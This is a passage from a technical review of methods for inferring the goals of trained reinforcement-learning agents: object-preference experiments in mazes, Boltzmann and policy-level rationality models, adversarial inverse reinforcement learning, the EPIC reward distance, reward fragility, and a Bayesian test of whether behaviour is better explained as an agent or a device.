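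Brown and Young first trained twelve agents to reach one object each. They then trained copies of these agents on a second goal, chosen from the red and black objects, which produced 96 more. The analysis of how preferences relate to training covers these 108 agents. They also trained 190 agents in mazes with a distractor object that did not affect the reward, for a total of 298.

Brown and Young then placed every agent in new mazes with two objects. They added a new colour and two new shapes, which brought the total to 24 objects and 276 possible pairs. For each pair, they ran 100 episodes and recorded how often the agent reached each object first and how often it reached neither within 200 steps.

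During training, the agents never had to choose between two rewarded objects, so their choices could have been inconsistent. Brown and Young tested whether each agent behaved as if every object had a score, with the odds of choosing one object over another depending exponentially on the difference in scores. If so, the odds must multiply. An agent that chooses A over B with probability 0.8, and B over C with probability 0.8, has odds of 4 to 1 for each choice, so its odds of choosing A over C must be 16 to 1, a probability of 0.94. If it chose A over C only 60% of the time, it would still rank the objects consistently, but no set of scores would reproduce all three probabilities.

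The researchers fitted the scores with the Elo chess rating system. For each agent, they fitted the scores on three quarters of the pairs and used them to predict the preferred object in the rest. Across all agents, the predictions were correct for 89.73% of held-out pairs, excluding near-ties in which the two rates differed by less than 10 percentage points.

This is good evidence that the agents had fairly stable rankings of objects, including some they had never seen in training. It is weaker evidence for the softmax formula, because any rule that gives the higher-scoring object a probability above one half predicts the same winner.

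Brown and Young also checked the probabilities. The average error was 9 percentage points, but the root-mean-square error was 18 points (a mean squared error of 0.034), so many predictions must have been close and some far off. Part of the error is sampling noise, which would average about 4 points for an evenly matched pair with 100 decided episodes.

Another of their results suggests that the formula is only approximately right. They gave every agent its own score for each of the 24 objects, fitted to all of its choices, and treated reaching neither object as a third option with a score of zero. The remaining Kullback-Leibler divergence was 0.092, whereas sampling noise alone would produce about 0.01 with 100 episodes per pair. Some of the excess may come from the third option, since an agent can reach neither object because it gets lost, not because it prefers neither.

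### What the agents came to prefer

To see which features an agent valued, Brown and Young averaged its scores over all objects with a given colour or shape. Shape generally mattered more than colour, in line with earlier findings about networks of this type. For example, the agent trained on a red cross preferred crosses to red objects. One exception was the agent trained on a red diamond, which strongly preferred red objects and only weakly preferred diamonds. Crosses had the strongest effect, and black, the colour of the walls, had the weakest.

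Agents kept valuing features of their earlier goals. An agent trained first on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still valued blue objects and diamonds after the second stage, even though that stage rewarded neither feature. When the two goals shared a feature, agents came to value that feature more, and the new feature gained less value. An agent trained on a red diamond and then on a red cross valued red even more after the second stage, but valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on the red cross.

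The agents also showed feature confusion, in which training on one feature changed the value of another that was absent from training. An observer who considered only "red" and "cross" as explanations for an agent trained on red crosses would miss these effects.

To predict such preferences from the training history, Brown and Young developed a method called latent policy gradients. It replaces the network, which has 4.8 million parameters, with ten numbers, and simulates how training would change them:

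1. Every object's value is a weighted combination of the ten numbers. The weights depend on its colour and shape, and allow for feature confusion.
2. The chance of reaching an object follows the softmax formula, with a value of zero for reaching nothing.
3. In each training stage, the method adjusts the ten numbers to make reaching the goal more likely, plus an entropy bonus of size τ. This pushes the goal's value towards 1/τ.
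4. The next stage starts from the numbers that the last one produced, so old preferences carry over.

All 298 agents share the same 57 fitted settings. The fitted τ is 0.698, which gives the training goal a value of 1.43 and a 0.81 probability of being reached when it is the only object. Under the full set of fitted settings, an agent trained on a red cross and offered a blue cross and a red ring should reach the cross in 58% of episodes, the ring in 9%, and neither in 33%.

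Brown and Young compared the method with several alternatives. The table gives the average divergence from the observed choices, where lower is better.

| Prediction | Divergence |
|---|---|
| Equal probability for every outcome | 0.368 |
| Last training stage only | 0.204 |
| All stages, without feature confusion | 0.177 |
| All stages, ignoring their order | 0.153 |
| Full method | 0.151 |
| Scores fitted to each agent's own choices | 0.092 |

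Ignoring the first stage makes the inferences much less accurate, while ignoring the order of the stages makes them only slightly less accurate. The method also worked on agents with two training stages when its settings were fitted only to agents with one. Its divergence on the two-stage agents was 0.185, about half that of a uniform guess.

An analyst who knows how a network was trained could use predictions of this kind as a prior over its learned goals. The fitted settings would not transfer directly, because Brown and Young used one algorithm, one type of network and one kind of maze, and trained each agent from a single random seed.

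### From choices of objects to single moves

Bayesian inverse planning usually needs the probability of each move, but Brown and Young measured where whole episodes ended and averaged the results over many mazes. A network that always goes to object A unless B is at least five squares closer might reach A in 80% of random mazes, even though it would make the same choice every time it ran in the same maze. An observer who treated the other 20% as noise and converted it into a β for single moves would misdescribe the network.

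Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, discuss this kind of repetition in people. They describe a commuter who takes route A to work four days in a row, although route B is the shortest of the three available. A model with a known reward and independent noise still predicts route B on the fifth day, because it treats each earlier choice as a separate error.

Their alternative applies the exponential formula to entire policies:

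P(π) ∝ exp(β J(π)),

where J(π) is the expected discounted reward from following policy π. The person draws one policy from this distribution and keeps to it. Better policies are more likely, but a person with a slightly bad policy repeats its mistakes. After each observed action, the observer updates the probability of every policy, so four days on route A make route A the likely choice for the fifth.

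Because there are far too many policies to list, Laidlaw and Dragan trained a network that takes a vector of random numbers as an extra input, so that each vector produces a different policy. Training favoured both high rewards and variety among the policies.

Laidlaw and Dragan tested the policy distribution on recordings of people playing Overcooked, a game in which two players cook and deliver soup. In all three kitchens, the maximum causal entropy policy predicted a player's next action no better than random guessing, even though it had the correct reward. The policy distribution predicted the actions nearly as well as a model trained on recordings of other Overcooked games. Laidlaw and Dragan left using the policy distribution to infer rewards for future work, and their evidence comes from people and simulated people.

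The argument applies at least as strongly to a trained network. Once its weights are fixed, a network without memory has the same action probabilities every time it returns to a state, so if those probabilities are wrong for its goal, it repeats the error on every visit.

### How repeated errors create false confidence

In the earlier example with goals A and B, an agent with β = 5 picks the better action for its goal with probability 0.73. Suppose the observer sees ten choices of the action that favours A.

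If every choice is independent, the odds of goal A rise to about 22,000 to 1. In a simplified version of Laidlaw and Dragan's model, training instead gives the network one fixed action in each state, which is the better action with probability 0.73 and the worse one otherwise. The first visit to a state reveals that action, and later visits add no evidence about the goal. The table gives the posterior for goal A under both models.

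| The ten observations | Independent choices | Fixed habits |
|---|---|---|
| Ten visits to one state | 0.99995 | 0.73 |
| Five visits to each of two states | 0.99995 | 0.88 |
| One visit to each of ten states | 0.99995 | 0.99995 |

In the first row, the observer who assumes independence is almost certain of an answer that is wrong 27% of the time. Observing more visits would only increase this false confidence. Reading the network's action probabilities directly doesn't help either, because it is equivalent to observing infinitely many visits.

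The last row is optimistic because it assumes that training forms the ten habits separately. Networks tend to respond in similar ways to similar inputs, so ten neighbouring squares of a corridor may provide little more evidence than one.

### Checks on held-out states

An analyst can run the missing direct test on a network before trusting a rationality model to infer its goal. The best place to start is an environment where the network's goal is not in doubt, because a bad fit could otherwise mean that either the reward or the rationality model is wrong. As Laidlaw and Dragan argue about people, a model that can't explain behaviour when the reward is known has little chance of recovering the reward from behaviour. These checks follow from the results above:

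- **Hold out whole mazes.** If steps from the same state appear in both the fitting data and the test data, a model that has only recorded the network's habits will seem to predict well.
- **Compare several sets of values.** Fit β separately for the Boltzmann-rational model, the maximum causal entropy model and PPO's Q^π, then compare their log probabilities in the held-out mazes. Random guessing and the network's average action frequencies are useful baselines.
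- **Plot the log-odds of two actions against the difference in their values.** The softmax formula predicts a straight line through zero with slope β. Mark the states that were rare in training, since a different slope there would show that one β is not enough.
- **Change the alternatives.** Pitis suggests checking whether the log-odds of two actions stay the same when other actions become available or disappear. Deleting one of the network's outputs and rescaling the rest would pass automatically, so the change has to be made in the maze, for instance by opening a third route that leaves the value of the first two unchanged.
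- **Look for repeated errors.** Group the errors by state and by similar states, and count each group once when calculating how much evidence there is for a goal. Retraining the network from several random seeds shows which errors are accidents of one training run.

The plot matters because a model can score well on average and still fit individual states badly. The ε-greedy agent in the earlier three-state environment chooses the better action 90% of the time in both Start and Middle, although the choice matters much less in Middle. With equal amounts of data from both states, the Boltzmann-rational model fits best with a β of about 7.6. It then improves on random guessing by 0.29 in log probability per choice, out of a possible 0.37. But it predicts that the agent will choose the better action 95% of the time in Start and 68% in Middle, instead of 90% in both.

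## Benchmarks with reinforcement-learning experts

Nobody appears to have tested the rationality models directly on trained networks, but papers on deep IRL routinely run the complete inference on such networks. These papers usually aim to teach robots by demonstration. To check a method, the researchers train a network, which they call the expert, on a known reward. They then record its behaviour and run IRL on the recordings without giving it the reward.

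In *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Ho and Ermon (2016) used this design on nine simulated control tasks, from balancing a pole on a cart to controlling a humanoid body. They trained the experts with trust region policy optimization (TRPO), a reinforcement-learning algorithm, and gave their method only a few recorded trajectories of about 50 steps each.

The same design tests whether IRL works on trained agents. The expert's mistakes come from its training rather than from a formula the experimenters chose. The experimenters can check the inferred reward against the training reward, but this check is valid only if the expert learned to pursue that reward.

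### Copying an expert without inferring a reward

Ho and Ermon studied maximum causal entropy IRL in which the reward can be any function of state and action, followed by reinforcement learning on the inferred reward. They proved that this produces a policy with the same occupancy measure as the expert's, meaning that it takes each action in each state as often as the expert does, with later steps discounted. If the aim is only to behave like the expert, a method can therefore match the occupancy measure directly, without inferring a reward.

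Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL) trains two networks against each other. The discriminator learns to distinguish the expert's steps from the imitator's, while the imitator learns by reinforcement learning to take steps that the discriminator classifies as the expert's. On most of the more complex simulated robots, the imitator almost always reached at least 70% of the expert's performance. On the humanoid, it matched the expert at every dataset size, while supervised copying never got above 60%.

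GAIL doesn't produce a usable reward. Once the imitator matches the expert, the best discriminator assigns every step a probability of 0.5, so its output can't be used to rank states.

### How adversarial IRL keeps the reward

Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, changed the discriminator so that a reward remains when training ends. Their discriminator calculates the probability that a step came from the expert as

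D(s, a, s′) = exp f(s, a, s′) / (exp f(s, a, s′) + π(a | s)),

where π is the imitator's current policy and f is a learned function. Adversarial IRL then repeats three steps:

1. Run the imitator and record what it does.
2. Adjust f to raise D on the expert's steps and lower it on the imitator's.
3. Give the imitator a reward of log D − log(1 − D) for each step, and improve its policy with any reinforcement-learning algorithm.

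The reward in the third step simplifies to f − log π. The imitator therefore maximizes f plus an entropy bonus, as in the maximum causal entropy model with β = 1.

Suppose the expert turns right 90% of the time and left 10% of the time in some state, while the imitator turns each way half the time. If both visit the state equally often, the best f is log 0.9 for right and log 0.1 for left. D is then 0.64 for right and 0.17 for left, and the imitator receives a reward of 0.59 for turning right and −1.61 for turning left. As the imitator's probabilities approach the expert's, D approaches 0.5 and both rewards approach zero, but f stays at log 0.9 and log 0.1.

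So f ends up as the logarithm of the expert's action probabilities. For a maximum causal entropy expert, this is the advantage, the soft value of the action minus the soft value of the state. The advantage is the true reward after potential shaping, with the state's value as the potential. The advantage favours turning right only because that led to the goal in the training maze, so it would be a poor reward in a maze with different walls.

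To separate the reward from the shaping, Fu and colleagues split f into two networks, g and h:

f(s, a, s′) = g(s) + γ h(s′) − h(s).

The network g takes only the current state as input, so it can't reward a move just because the expert usually makes it. The network h can represent the shaping term. If the true reward depends only on the state and each move has a deterministic outcome, then after successful training g equals the true reward plus a constant, and h equals the value of the state plus a constant.

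### Conditions for recovering the reward

This result also requires the environment to meet a condition that Fu and colleagues call decomposability. Two states are linked if the agent can reach either of them in one step from the same state. An environment is decomposable if all its states are linked, either directly or through a chain of links. The T maze meets this condition because the agent can reach any of the four squares in one move from the junction, including the junction itself, where it stays if it bumps into the wall.

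A chessboard on which the agent must move to an adjacent square at every step does not satisfy this condition. Every move takes the agent to a square of the other colour, so no white square is linked to a black one. With a discount of 0.9, an observer could add 9 to the reward of every white square and subtract 10 from that of every black square without changing the predicted behaviour, because the discounted changes add up to the same total on every route from a given square. But if a new version of the game let the agent stand still, the altered reward would give it an extra 9 for each step it stayed on a white square.

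Fu and colleagues also stated a version of the theorem for uncertain outcomes, but *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) gives a counterexample with three states. The agent never leaves two of them, and from the third it moves to each of the three states with equal probability. All three states are linked, yet if no action changes these probabilities, an observer can learn nothing about the reward from the agent's choices.

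Zhang and colleagues propose instead that the rank of P − I must be one less than the number of states, where P is the matrix of probabilities of moving between states under the expert's policy and I is the identity matrix. This condition excludes their own counterexample but not similar ones. If every action in every state leads to a completely random next state, P − I has the required rank, but the agent's choices still reveal nothing. The recovery result is therefore safest when each action in a given state has only one possible outcome.

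Requiring the reward to depend only on the state is also restrictive, because rewards for simulated robots often include a penalty for effort, which depends on the action. The proof assumes that the expert follows the maximum causal entropy model, so it depends on a rationality model as much as the Bayesian methods do.

### Moving the walls and disabling the legs

Fu and colleagues first tested adversarial IRL on random MDPs with 16 states, four actions and a reward of 1 for acting in one particular state. When g could depend only on the state, the method recovered the true reward up to a constant. When g could also depend on the action, it recovered a shaped advantage instead. They then changed the transition probabilities and computed the best policy for each inferred reward. The state-only reward led to optimal behaviour, while the state-action reward led to behaviour only slightly better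 than random choice.

In a larger test, a point had to move around a wall to reach a goal. The researchers then changed the wall to block the old route and trained new agents on each inferred reward in the changed maze. Only the state-only version of adversarial IRL consistently led agents to the goal. The state-action rewards encouraged them to take the old route into the wall.

The researchers also trained a four-legged robot, the ant, to run forwards, then shrank and disabled two of its legs. An agent trained on the inferred state-only reward turned to face forwards and crawled with its hind legs, for an average score of 130.3. GAIL's original policy scored −58.8 on the disabled ant. An agent trained on the true reward scored 315.5, so the inferred reward was a much worse training signal, although it captured the right direction of travel.

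Restricting the reward to depend only on state helps with transfer but can make imitation worse. On HalfCheetah, a two-legged running robot whose true reward depends partly on its actions, the expert scored 1811. The imitator scored 1840 with a state-action reward but only 892 with a state-only one, and GAIL scored 1643. A researcher who chose between the two versions by imitation score would therefore pick the state-action one, which cannot separate the reward from the shaping.

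### Three ways to score an inferred reward

These experiments use different measures of success, which can disagree:

- **Return of the imitating policy.** The return is the total true reward the imitator collects. A high return shows that the imitator learned to act well in the original environment, which GAIL also achieves without a reward.
- **Distance to the true reward.** The researchers compare the two functions directly, without training a policy.
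- **Return after retraining in a changed environment.** The researchers freeze the inferred reward, train a new agent on it from scratch, and score that agent by the true reward.

Retraining from scratch in the original environment is an easier version of the last test, but it still exposes rewards that work only for an imitator trained alongside them.

*Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis et al., 2020) explains why a policy's return can be a misleading measure of the reward it was trained on. Suppose the true reward ranks three states A, B, C from best to worst, but the inferred reward ranks them A, C, B. An agent trained on either reward goes to A if it can. If A becomes unreachable, an agent trained on the inferred reward goes to C, the worst state under the true reward. Researchers can find such an error by changing the environment, but only if they happen to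 make a change that exposes it. Retraining can also make a good reward look bad, because reinforcement learning sometimes fails to optimize it.

### The EPIC distance

To compare rewards directly, Gleave and colleagues introduced the equivalent-policy invariant comparison (EPIC) distance. It first removes potential shaping by converting each reward into a canonical form:

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γ R(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γ R(S, A, S′)].

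Here S and S′ are randomly drawn states, A is a randomly drawn action, and E is the average over these draws. The formula adds the discounted average reward for leaving s′, subtracts the average reward for leaving s, and subtracts a constant. Shaping that raises a state's potential changes the reward for entering that state and the average reward for leaving it by amounts that cancel in the formula.

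The distance between two rewards is then

D = √((1 − ρ) / 2),

where ρ is the Pearson correlation between their canonical forms over a chosen set of transitions. Multiplying a reward by a positive number has no effect on ρ. The distance is 0 for rewards that differ only in scale and shaping, 0.71 for uncorrelated rewards, and 1 for opposite ones.

For example, in a world with two rooms, a reward might pay 1 for every step that ends in the right-hand room. The table compares this reward, shaped with a discount of 0.9 and a potential of 2 in the right-hand room and 0 in the left, with a reward of 1 for staying in the same room.

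| Move | Reward for ending on the right | Same reward, shaped | Canonical form of both | Canonical form of the reward for staying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left to left | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Left to right | 1 | 2.8 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Right to left | 0 | −2 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Right to right | 1 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The original and shaped rewards have the same canonical form, so the distance between them is 0. Without conversion to that form, it would be 0.31. The reward for staying is uncorrelated with them, so its distance from each is 0.71.

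Gleave and colleagues proved that a small distance limits the regret, which is the true return an agent loses by acting optimally for the inferred reward. The regret is at most

16 K ‖R‖ D / (1 − γ),

where ‖R‖ is the typical size of the true reward, and K is large if the optimal policies often make transitions that are rare in the chosen set. With a discount of 0.99 the bound is 1,600 K ‖R‖ D, so it is informative only for small distances. A large distance doesn't guarantee a large regret either, since two quite different rewards may still lead to the same behaviour in a particular environment.

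EPIC does not use the environment's transition probabilities. This makes it useful for predicting behaviour in new environments, but it can penalize an inferred reward for errors on impossible moves. It also counts S′-redistribution as a difference, although that does not affect behaviour in the original environment. According to the survey *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a later measure called DARD takes the transitions into account, and a family of measures called STARC gives upper and lower bounds on the difference in performance.

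### Adversarial IRL in the point maze

Gleave and colleagues applied EPIC to the moving-wall task of Fu and colleagues, now known as PointMaze. They tested four learned rewards and one they designed. The regression reward was learned from numerical labels of the true reward, the preference reward from simulated comparisons between trajectories, and the other two through adversarial IRL. The reward they designed, called "mirage", matched the true reward except for an even larger reward at a rarely visited spot far from the goal.

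The table gives each distance for transitions from an expert and for a mixture of expert and random behaviour. The returns are averages over nine training runs, and values closer to zero are better.

| Reward | Distance, expert only | Distance, mixture | Return of the imitator | Return after retraining, same maze | Return after retraining, wall moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.00 | 0.00 | – | −5.2 | −6.6 |
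| Regression | 0.03 | 0.03 | – | −5.5 | −6.3 |
| Preferences | 0.10 | 0.06 | – | −5.6 | −5.0 |
| Adversarial IRL, state only | 0.52 | 0.40 | −5.4 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| Adversarial IRL, state and action | 0.93 | 0.89 | −5.1 | −30.7 | −29.0 |
| Mirage | 0.00 | 0.40 | – | −30.4 | −29.1 |

Both imitators trained by adversarial IRL did about as well as an agent trained on the true reward. But new agents trained on the same inferred rewards failed, even in the original maze. Gleave and colleagues suggest that the rewards were reasonable on the transitions the imitators made, but not on those a new agent makes while learning.

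The state-action reward's distance of 0.89 from the true reward corresponds to a correlation of −0.6, so it tended to be low where the true reward was high. The state-only reward had a correlation of about 0.67 with the true reward on the mixture, which was still not enough to train an agent.

These results conflict with those of Fu and colleagues, whose state-only reward led new agents to the goal after the wall moved. The comparison doesn't show which detail of training caused the difference, but success on this task depends on more than the recovery theorem.

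The mirage reward shows that EPIC can fail to detect a bad reward when it is calculated only on an expert's transitions. An expert almost never goes near the mirage, so the distance was practically zero, although agents trained on this reward did as badly as any. The random moves in the mixture reached the false goal often enough to reveal the flaw. Records of only a trained network's normal behaviour have the same limitation as the expert's transitions.

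### The choice of algorithm for the imitator

Adversarial IRL can use any reinforcement-learning algorithm to train its imitator. Zhang and colleagues compared SAC, which rewards the imitator for acting randomly, with PPO. On four simulated robots, SAC learned faster and came close to the expert's return.

PPO, however, produced rewards that transferred better. The researchers inferred rewards with each algorithm in one environment, then used them to train new agents in another. The five tests used three point mazes with moved or added walls and two ants with disabled or lengthened legs. In all five, rewards inferred with PPO and then optimized with SAC led to returns close to those from the true reward. This held for six versions of the reward saved at different points late in training, so it did not depend on exactly when training stopped. Rewards inferred with SAC did poorly whichever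 algorithm trained the new agent.

Zhang and colleagues explain the difference with a theorem about an expert trained without an entropy bonus. If the SAC imitator receives a bonus of α times its entropy, the reward that makes it act like the expert contains an extra term,

γ α E[log π(a′ | s′)],

which penalizes moves to states where the expert acts randomly. With a discount of 0.9 and α = 0.2, the penalty is 0.12 for a move to a state where the expert chooses evenly between two actions. The method has to include this penalty to cancel the bonus the imitator would get there. The same error appeared in the earlier example of a PPO agent, where assuming the maximum causal entropy model created a penalty for moving on to a second decision.

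The extra term disappears if the expert never acts randomly, and it cancels if the expert was trained with the same bonus. The theorem therefore describes a mismatch between the expert's rationality and the imitator's, so it doesn't show that SAC is unsuitable in general. It also leaves out the −log π in the imitator's reward, which acts as an entropy bonus whichever algorithm is used. The experiments are better evidence than the theorem that the choice of algorithm matters.

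### Retraining failures with rewards learned from preferences

In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Duan and colleagues (2023) studied what makes retraining fail. They inferred rewards from preferences instead of demonstrations. A simulated judge chose between short pieces of behaviour by applying the Bradley-Terry model to the true reward, so the method's assumption about how the judge chose was correct.

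An agent called the sampler generated the behaviour and learned from the inferred reward as it improved. The researchers then froze the reward, trained a new agent on it from scratch, and compared the two agents' true returns. In HalfCheetah, they gave the sampler between one and eight million training steps while keeping the number of comparisons fixed. More training improved the sampler but made the new agents worse.

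The likely explanation is that after eight million steps, most of the behaviour the judge compared was already good, so the reward network learned little about how to get from bad behaviour to good. A new agent starts out behaving badly, so it gets little useful guidance from that network. After one million steps, the comparisons covered good and bad behaviour more evenly. The researchers didn't find a significant effect of this kind in their small grid environments.

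One of those grids had two rooms connected by a doorway, with a reward for staying in the inner room. The sampler rarely visited the outer room, so the reward network had little data from it and sometimes gave squares there a high reward by accident. New agents could then head for those squares and earn almost no true reward. Averaging five reward networks reduced these accidental peaks, and every new agent did at least as well as its sampler. Averaging had almost no effect on the sampler itself, so measuring the sampler's return would not have revealed the problem.

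IRL could be at least as vulnerable, because demonstrations from a good expert contain very little bad behaviour. The PointMaze results fit this explanation, but McKinney and colleagues did not test rewards inferred from demonstrations. In *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) examined learned rewards with saliency methods, which estimate how much each part of the input affects a network's output. They found that the rewards often relied on incidental features of the environment.

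### Benchmarks from 2025 and 2026

Some recent papers compare an inferred reward with the true one. *Subtask-Aware Visual Reward Learning from Segmented Demonstrations* (2025) learned rewards from demonstrations divided into subtasks. The table gives the EPIC distances between these learned rewards and hand-written ones on four simulated robot-arm tasks, and the best and worst distances from three other methods.

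| Task | New method | Best alternative | Worst alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening a door | 0.49 | 0.56 | 0.71 |
| Pushing an object | 0.54 | 0.61 | 0.71 |
| Inserting a peg | 0.47 | 0.58 | 0.70 |
| Sweeping an object into a hole | 0.47 | 0.62 | 0.70 |

The worst alternative was no closer to the true reward than an unrelated function. The new method was clearly better, but its distances correspond to correlations of only 0.42 to 0.56 with the true reward. The paper also reports a distance of 0.07 on a furniture-assembly task. That distance was measured against the task's division into subtasks, which is close to the information the method learned from, so it doesn't show that the method recovered a reward.

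*A Behavior-first approach to Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) groups demonstrations by style before inferring a reward for each group. On four simulated robots, including HalfCheetah, its rewards were closer to the true ones, measured by EPIC distance, than those of a GAIL-based method. On a fifth task, where an arm could reach a target in more than one configuration, the rewards for the separate styles were far from the true reward, which depends only on the fingertip's position. Taking the highest of these rewards in each situation reduced the distance. A network's habits can thus affect its inferred reward even when the training reward did not depend on them.

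Other recent papers use the phrase "reward recovery" for tests of behaviour. *Hyperbolic Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses Objectworld, a grid in which the true reward depends on the distances to objects of two colours. It scores the inferred reward by expected value difference, the true value lost by acting on that reward. *Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching* (2026) reports success rates in mazes and the number of kitchen tasks completed, and on two harder tasks checks whether the reward distinguishes good trajectories from bad ones. *Generalize and Guide* (Liu and Zhang, 2026) reports an average success rate of 81.2% when learning new tasks from few demonstrations, 24.7 percentage points above the strongest alternative for each task. These measures are sensible for robotics, but a method can do well on them even if its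 inferred reward is wrong about everything the agent didn't need to do.

Greater similarity to the true reward doesn't always lead to better behaviour either. For rewards written as code, *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) found almost no overall correlation between EPIC distance and benchmark score, −0.08 on one set of tasks and 0.08 on another. On the second set, the design methods produced rewards 0.3 to 0.45 from the reference reward, compared with 0.74 for random rewards. Two of the rewards that failed in PointMaze were at a similar distance, 0.40 on the mixture of transitions. A moderate distance is therefore a poor guide to whether a reward can train a good agent.

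### Experts chosen for high return

A trained agent's goal is easier to infer when the agent is an expert with a high return. Such an agent has learned to do what the training reward encourages, at least in the training environment, so it is fairly reasonable to score the inferred reward against the training reward. Its mistakes are also small, so a wrong rationality model distorts the inference less. The one disadvantage is that the agent rarely shows what it would do away from its usual path.

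Even a good expert can stop pursuing the training reward when the environment changes. Gleave and colleagues note that policies trained in the original point maze run straight into the wall after it moves. A reward that leads new agents around the wall describes the training reward well, but it doesn't predict what the original network does. The state-action rewards that Fu and colleagues considered failures, because they favoured the old route, may predict the network's behaviour better. A method can therefore score well on a transfer test by recovering what the developers wanted, even if the network learned something narrower.

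There is much less evidence about agents that trained badly or learned something unintended, which are the ones developers most need to examine. Hong and colleagues' Lunar Lander test with partly trained networks is a limited exception. A harder benchmark would include networks with both poor and good returns. It would also score each inferred reward by how well it predicts the same network's behaviour after the walls are moved, without retraining the network.

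## Comparing an agent explanation with a device explanation

Inverse reinforcement learning can find a reward that fits any behaviour, even that of a falling stone, so finding one doesn't show that a system has a goal. Baker and colleagues avoided this problem by telling their volunteers that the dots were agents. We can't assume that a trained network is an agent, because it may have learned only a collection of reflexes. An observer should therefore first test whether a goal explains the behaviour better than a device model, which maps inputs directly to outputs.

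*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) turns this question into a calculation. It starts from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's distinction between explaining a system by its physical mechanism and explaining it by its beliefs and desires. The mechanism better explains a stone, because a wish to reach the ground wouldn't account for the parabola it follows. For a thermostat, the two explanations are about equally simple. The policy network of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, plays well without searching ahead. Although it only reacts to the board, "it wants to win" is a far shorter description of it than a list of its weights.

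### Two mixtures and Bayes' rule

Orseau and colleagues used a grid world in which a figure moves up, down, left or right among walls and four coloured balloons. Under the agent hypothesis, the figure has one of four goals, each a reward of 1 for reaching a particular balloon. The observer solves the MDP for each goal to find the best moves in every square, then assumes that the figure is ε-greedy. With probability 1 − ε it picks one of the best moves, and otherwise it picks one of the others. Unlike in the Boltzmann-rational model, the likelihood depends on how many mistakes the figure makes but not on how much expected reward each mistake loses.

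The observer doesn't know ε, so the method averages over every value from 0 to 1, treating all of them as equally likely. If m of the T observed moves were among the best, the average of (1 − ε)^m ε^(T − m) is

1 / ((T + 1) · C(T, m)),

where C(T, m) is the number of ways to choose m steps out of T. To get the likelihood of the goal, the observer also divides by the number of moves the figure could have picked from at each step, counting only the best moves if it chose well and only the others if it didn't. Suppose every square has one best move and three worse ones. Ten best moves in a row have a likelihood of 1/11, and nine best moves with one mistake have a likelihood of 1/330. Random guessing would give any particular sequence a likelihood of about one in a million. The likelihood of the agent hypothesis is the average over the four goals.

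Under the device hypothesis, the figure reacts only to its last move and to what it is facing, which can be a wall, an empty square or one of the four balloons. This makes 24 contexts. A deterministic rule assigns one of four moves to each context, so there are 4²⁴ (about 280 trillion) rules. Orseau and colleagues allowed for errors here too, by treating all sets of move probabilities in a context as equally likely beforehand. The first move in a context then has a probability of 1/4. If the figure has made the same move there n times and no other, the probability that it makes that move again is (n + 1)/(n + 4).

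Finally, the observer gives the two hypotheses equal prior probability and applies Bayes' rule, so the posterior odds for the agent hypothesis equal the agent likelihood divided by the device likelihood.

For example, suppose the figure takes ten steps up an open corridor towards a distant balloon, and moving up is the only best move for that goal and never a best move for the other three. The agent likelihood is 1/11 times the prior of 1/4 for that goal, or 1/44. The figure takes every step in the same context, facing an empty square after moving up, so the device likelihood is 1/4 × 2/5 × 3/6 and so on for ten steps, which comes to 1/286. The odds are 6.5 to 1 for an agent, because the agent hypothesis allows only four goals, while under the device hypothesis the figure's behaviour in this context has to be estimated from scratch. However, a figure that keeps going until something blocks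 it would take the same steps.

### The grid-world cases

The table gives the negative log-likelihood of each path. Lower is better, and a difference of d means odds of e^d to 1.

| Behaviour | Device | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Circling for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 |
| Turning whenever a wall is ahead | 20.09 | 45.55 |
| Going straight to a balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 |
| Reaching a balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 83.53 | 72.04 |
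| Changing goals, one fixed goal assumed | 64.5 | 92.1 |
| Changing goals, switches allowed | 64.5 | 30.3 |
| 100 random moves | 141.64 | 144.11 |

Going straight to a balloon favors the agent hypothesis by about 940 to 1, while circling favors the device hypothesis by more than 200 million to 1. The agent hypothesis predicted the circling path worse than guessing evenly among the four moves, which would have scored 34.7.

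The roundabout path shows that the agent hypothesis can be favored over the device hypothesis without fitting the data well. Guessing would have scored 91.5. The goals improved on that score only moderately, but the simple reflexes improved on it less, so the odds still favor an agent by nearly 100,000 to 1.

For the figure that changed goals, the result depended on the agent model. The figure set off towards one balloon, turned away before reaching it, and went to the green one. Under a model with a single fixed goal, half of this path counts as a long series of mistakes, and the odds were about a trillion to 1 in favour of a device. Orseau and colleagues then added a switching prior, under which the agent changes goals at step t with probability 1/(t + 1). With this prior, the odds were about 700 trillion to 1 in favour of an agent.

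With four goals, each switch adds about log(t + 1) + log 4 to the score, or 4.6 at step 25, which is small compared with the 62 points by which the switching model lowered it. But guessing a single move adds only log 4, so an observer can't make random behaviour look purposeful by assuming a new goal at every step.

For the random moves, the posterior probability of a device is 0.92. But random guessing would have scored 138.6, better than either hypothesis, so the high posterior doesn't mean that the figure was following a reflex. Bayes' rule only compares the explanations the observer has supplied, so it helps to check the more probable one against random guessing too.

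The experimenters, not a learned policy, steered the figure in all of these cases. The results therefore show how the calculation responds to clear examples, but not how often it would classify a trained network correctly.

### How the choice of hypotheses changes the verdict

In the corridor example, changing either set of hypotheses can reverse the result, even when the figure's behaviour stays the same. If the observer considers 100 goals instead of four, and still only one fits, the agent likelihood falls to 1/1,100 and the odds become 3.8 to 1 for a device. If the observer keeps the four goals but considers only one reflex, "keep going", with an unknown error rate, the device likelihood rises to 1/11 and the odds become 4 to 1 for a device.

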